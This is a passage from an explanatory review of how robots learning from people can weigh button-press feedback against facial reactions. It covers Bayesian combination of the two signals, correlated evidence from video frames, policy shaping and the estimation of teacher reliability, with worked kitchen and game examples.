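A neural network that combined people's head, eye and facial movements with the type of robot action predicted skill ratings with an average error of 1.16 points. This was significantly better than always guessing the average rating, but the network's predictions of appropriateness and entertainment ratings were not. Even the skill result is weak evidence that people's movements help predict ratings, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test a model that used only the type of action. A camera that turns away from its subject probably gets a low rating regardless of the subject's facial movements.

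### A press can be wrong too

When a person's facial reaction disagrees with their explicit feedback, it isn't safe to assume that the face is misleading, even though explicit feedback, such as a button press, is deliberate. For example, one participant in the dance study frowned, sighed, closed their eyes for a couple of seconds, looked away and frowned again during a demonstration. When the robot asked whether it had danced correctly, they said "affirmative".

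The person may have frowned because they were tired of the dance, even though it was correct. Or they may have noticed a mistake but answered positively to finish sooner, since a "negative" answer meant teaching the limb again. In early tests of the setup, Hayes and colleagues had seen people ignore mistakes, sometimes deliberately in order to move on.

Politeness can have the same effect. It may help explain why the Space Invaders players in the laboratory mostly pressed "good job". Some of those presses may reflect real satisfaction, because the robot wasn't necessarily doing badly. But a person who presses "good" to encourage a robot can easily look doubtful at the same time.

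People may also press a button to rate a robot's behaviour relative to what it did before. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog with scripted behaviour. Depending on the participant, the dog behaved badly, passably or well in two early rounds. Everyone then judged the same first step in the last round. Their feedback tended to be positive if the dog had behaved badly before and negative otherwise. A person can therefore press "good" to mean "better than last time" while their face still shows that the behaviour isn't good enough.

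A late button press can make explicit feedback seem to conflict with a person's reaction when it doesn't. Suppose the robot passes the sauce at the right moment and then immediately passes the cheese too early. The person presses the "good" button to reward the sauce, but the press registers just after the cheese arrives, when the person is already frowning at it. A system that attaches both signals to the latest action will record both approval and disapproval of the cheese, even though the person judged each action consistently.

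### Weighing one press against one frown

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the two signals if the robot knows how often each is right. Suppose presses are right 95% of the time and face readings 70%, with the same accuracy for good and bad actions. The robot starts with no opinion about its last action. It then receives a "good" press and a "bad" face reading:

odds that the action was good = (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70) = 19 × 0.43 = 8.1

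Odds of 8.1 to 1 are a probability of 89%. The frown lowers the robot's confidence from 95 to 89% but doesn't change its conclusion. Counting the outcomes of 1,000 actions, each with a press and a face reading, gives the same answer:

| | Face reading right | Face reading wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Press right | 665 | 285 |
| Press wrong | 35 | 15 |

The signals conflict on 320 actions, and the press is right on 285 (89%) of them. The table also shows that random errors alone would make the signals disagree on about a third of all actions, so a robot shouldn't treat every mismatch as meaningful.

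With these accuracies, a single face reading can never overturn a press, so a robot that acts on the more likely verdict would behave the same if it ignored the face whenever it had a press. Face readings can still help the robot judge which presses to be less sure of, and they can provide some evidence about the many actions that get no press.

### One frown counted four times

A camera takes many images of one frown. If the robot treats four "bad" frames as independent evidence, the calculation becomes

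19 × (0.30 / 0.70)⁴ = 0.64

which is a probability of 39%, so the robot now concludes that the action was probably bad. Nothing about the person has changed. At 30 frames a second, a common speed for a camera, four frames cover less than a seventh of a second. A frown that lasted a full second would reduce the probability that the action was good to about 1 in 6 billion.

The simplest remedy is to count each reaction once, however many frames it fills, which restores the 89%. But someone who frowns, looks away and frowns again may have given more evidence than someone who frowned once. A rough correction used in statistics replaces the number of readings, n, with

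effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

where the correlation says how closely the errors in the readings go together. At a correlation of 0.8, four frames count as about 1.2 readings, and the probability comes to about 87%. The designer has to measure the correlation from recordings in which the right answer is known.

A person's facial expression and button press may also share errors. Someone who wants to be kind may both smile and press "good", so the smile adds little evidence beyond the press. A decoder trained on explicit signals, like the one that learned from joystick releases, has a similar problem. If the robot treats the two signals as independent, it will be too confident when they agree.

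A single accuracy figure can also hide a person's tendency to press "good" after bad actions out of politeness. Suppose nine out of ten robot actions are good, and someone presses "good" after all of those and after half of the bad ones. Their presses are right 95% of the time. If the robot assumes that errors are equally likely after good and bad actions, then after a "good" press and a "bad" face reading it will estimate a 1.3% chance that the action was bad. The true figure for this person is 11.5%. A robot should therefore estimate separately how often people press "good" after a bad action and "bad" after a good one.

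### The same conflict under four rules

The systems in the earlier sections handle conflicts in four ways, although most of them don't calculate a probability that an action was good. The table shows each rule applied to the same example. For the fading rule, the example uses a cue whose weight has fallen to half. For the scaling rule, the weight on the press is the probability of "good" based on the face alone.

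| Rule | Chance of "good" after one "bad" frame | After four, treated as independent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signal decides | 95% | 95% | Accepts a polite, late or mistaken press |
| Cue's weight fades | 93% | 78% | Errors early on, lost preferences later |
| Cue scales other data | 71% | 52% | Discards good data |
| Both enter one likelihood | 89% | 39% | Counts one reaction many times |

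The drilling robot follows the explicit signal, since only a hand gesture can select a new target. This rule cannot catch errors in the explicit signal, so in the example the 50 wrong presses per 1,000 would all go uncorrected. The rule suits a robot whose explicit signal is a correction, because people rarely point to the wrong target out of politeness.

DQN-TAMER gradually lowers the weight on a person's reactions, so a frown that changes the robot's behaviour early in training can have no effect later. A biased decoder therefore does most of its harm early on, and preferences that show only in reactions can be lost later. Both DQN-TAMER and the simulated arm that learned from brain responses at a constant weight balance reactions against the task reward, not against a second human signal. Kim presents the lack of explicit human intervention as an advantage, but it also leaves the person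 without a button to overrule the decoder.

The arm that avoided the wine glass used the brain response to scale other data. If a frown scales a button press in the same way, it can weaken a "good" press but never turn it into a "bad" one, so even after four frames the estimate stays just above 50%. This limits the harm from counting one reaction repeatedly. But a misread face can nearly erase a correct press, a serious loss when people press only a few times a minute, and a "good" press made out of politeness still pushes the robot slightly in the wrong direction.

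PIE puts both signals into one likelihood, so a large amount of weak evidence can outweigh a press. The fading rule also allows this while the cue keeps some weight, but at half weight it takes seven "bad" frames instead of four. This helps when the evidence is ten separate occasions on which the cook put the cheese back, but if it is ten frames of one grimace, the robot will overrule the person without good reason. PIE avoids the worst of this problem because it uses task actions, which are separate events, rather than video. Extending it to faces would require a way to decide where one reaction ends and the next begins.

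### Estimating reliability during learning

All of these calculations depend on knowing how reliable each signal is. A method called policy shaping makes that number explicit. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each piece of feedback as a statement about whether an action was the best one, and use C for the probability that the statement is correct. If Δ is the number of "good" labels minus the number of "bad" ones for an action, then

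chance that the action is best = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose the robot can fetch sauce or cheese, and the person has pressed "good" twice after it fetched the sauce. If C is 0.8, the feedback gives the sauce a 94% chance of being the better choice. The robot then multiplies this by what it has learned from the task. If its own experience favours the cheese by 70 to 30, the combined chance for the sauce is 87%. If C is 0.55, the combined chance for the sauce is only 39%, so the robot fetches the cheese.

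Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with programs as teachers. When the feedback was perfect and followed every action, policy shaping learned faster than three methods that convert feedback into a reward or value. When feedback followed half the actions and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping did best in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it did worse than a method that adds a bonus for approved actions when the robot chooses what to do. The researchers also gave policy shaping the correct value of C, an advantage a real robot wouldn't have.

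Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, removed that advantage by estimating C during learning, as *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) had done earlier. The algorithm doesn't know which actions are best, so it alternates between two estimates. It uses the robot's experience and the feedback to estimate the probability that each action is best, and then works out how often the teacher's labels fit those probabilities:

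C = (P × number of "good" labels + (1 − P) × number of "bad" labels) / total labels

where P is the current probability that the action is best. If someone labels the sauce "good" three times and "bad" once, and P is 0.9, this step gives a C of 0.7. The algorithm repeats the two steps, then averages the results over the situations the robot encounters. It gives more influence to situations with more feedback and, by a rough measure, more experience of the task.

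In a simulated Pac-Man game with eight teachers, whose true reliability ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the algorithm's reliability estimates settled near the correct values. The agent learned faster than one that assumed a reliability of 0.8 for everyone. With a single teacher, assuming the wrong fixed reliability severely damaged performance. Teachers at 0.2 and 0.8 were about equally helpful once the algorithm had estimated their reliability, because someone who is wrong 80% of the time is informative if the agent reverses what they say.

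The formula can use feedback from sources other than a button, so a designer could treat the face and the button as two teachers with separate values of C. If someone smiles at mistakes, as several people in the dance study seem to have done, the algorithm could learn to treat that person's smiles as negative feedback. It would still have to count each reaction only once, because it multiplies the evidence from different teachers as if they were independent.

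Yamagata and colleagues judge whether a teacher is correct by what the agent learns from the task reward. This is reasonable in Pac-Man but can fail in a kitchen. Suppose the recipe makes the robot 90% sure that cheese should come next, but the cook wants sauce and labels it "good" three times and "bad" once by mistake. P is now 0.1, so the same step gives a C of 0.3. At that value, two more "good" presses than "bad" ones give sauce an estimated 16% chance of being best, so the robot learns to do the opposite of what the cook asks.

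Yamagata and colleagues recognise that a low estimate may point to a fault in the reward function as well as in the teacher, and they want a human manager to investigate. A household robot has no such manager, so it would be safer to stop C from falling below 0.5 for presses. The robot could then ignore the cook's instructions but never reverse them. Reversal may be worth allowing for facial expressions.

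A single average reliability for each person may also be too crude. Yamagata and colleagues propose estimating reliability separately for groups of situations. This would suit cues well, because a player's face might be a fair guide to the partner's behaviour during quiet play but almost useless just after the player loses a life. However, there would be less data for estimating reliability in each group.

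Being frequent doesn't necessarily make up for a cue's unreliability. In the simulations in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), the consistency of advice affected learning much more than its frequency. In the running example, it takes four independent face readings to outweigh one press. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz extend policy shaping to tasks with too many situations to list. They train a neural network while treating the truth behind each press as unknown. In simulations, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

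Recent systems that use real people's cues adjust for reliability more simply. PIE fits one coefficient for actions and one for presses on a practice pizza, then keeps both fixed. The 2025 assembly robot that detects reactions to errors temporarily raises its threshold for facial reactions after the person says nothing is wrong. This adjustment is a crude estimate of reliability, but it uses the person's own answer as the standard.

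### Asking the person

A robot that can't tell which signal is wrong could ask the person. Candon (2023), in *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents*, suggests that a robot could respond to a suspected negative reaction by asking whether its last action was unwanted, what it should have done instead, or why the action was wrong. In the 2025 interview with AIhub, Candon still described asking for feedback at the moment of a reaction as something to try.

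The three questions differ in how well they protect against politeness. If the robot asks whether the action was fine, someone who pressed "good" to be kind will probably say yes, and the robot would then count one polite judgement twice. Asking what to do instead lets the person offer a correction without having to criticise the robot. Asking why could reveal that the frown was about a lost life or a hot pan, but that question takes the most effort to answer.

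Whether the robot should ask a question depends on how serious a mistake would be. After a "good" press and one "bad" reading, the chance that the action was bad is 11%. If an answer would reliably prevent the mistake from recurring, asking is worthwhile when the mistake is more than about nine times as bad as the interruption. A mistake with a drill near an aircraft might be that serious, but one with a jar of sauce seldom would be. If someone pressed four times a minute and the signals conflicted a third of the time, a robot that asked about every conflict would interrupt more than once a minute. Asking only about conflicts that recur after the same kind of action would be better.

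### Data that would tell noise from politeness

Researchers can't tell whether button presses or facial reactions are at fault by measuring how often the two agree. If the presses are 95% accurate and the reactions are 70% accurate, they agree on 68% of actions. The agreement rate is the same if those accuracies are reversed, or if both signals are 80% accurate.

A third source of evidence, such as whether the person then uses the cheese or puts it back, can separate these cases. The table assumes that this later action reveals the person's real judgement 90% of the time and that errors in the three signals are independent.

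| | Press 95%, face 70% | Press 70%, face 95% | Both 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press matches face | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Press matches later action | 86% | 66% | 74% |
| Face matches later action | 66% | 86% | 74% |

If people often press "good" out of politeness, they should undo the robot's work much more often after a "good" press with a frown than after one with a smile. If faces are mostly noise, they should rarely undo it even after a frown. With the accuracies in the running example, and equal numbers of good and bad actions, about 11% of actions that get a "good" press and a frown are bad, compared with 2% of those that get a "good" press and a smile. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 120 "good" presses with a frown and 120 with a smile, even if people's later behaviour always showed whether the action was bad. The dance study reported one clear mismatch among 11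 people.

Researchers would also need a precise record of when each reaction began, when the press came and what else was happening, including the person's own mistakes. This record could show that the late press was about the sauce and the scowl was about the lost life. Recordings of the same person working while the robot does nothing would show how often they frown anyway.

A polite person may also refrain from undoing the robot's work, so politeness needs a separate test. The test could build on the video ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected. Their participants took about five to seven minutes to rate the 12 actions in each interaction on three qualities. Researchers could save time by showing people only the moments of conflict and some moments of agreement to hide the purpose. Half the participants could rate these moments in private and half with the robot listening. If the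 private ratings were lower for the same kinds of action, people were probably being too kind when they pressed "good".
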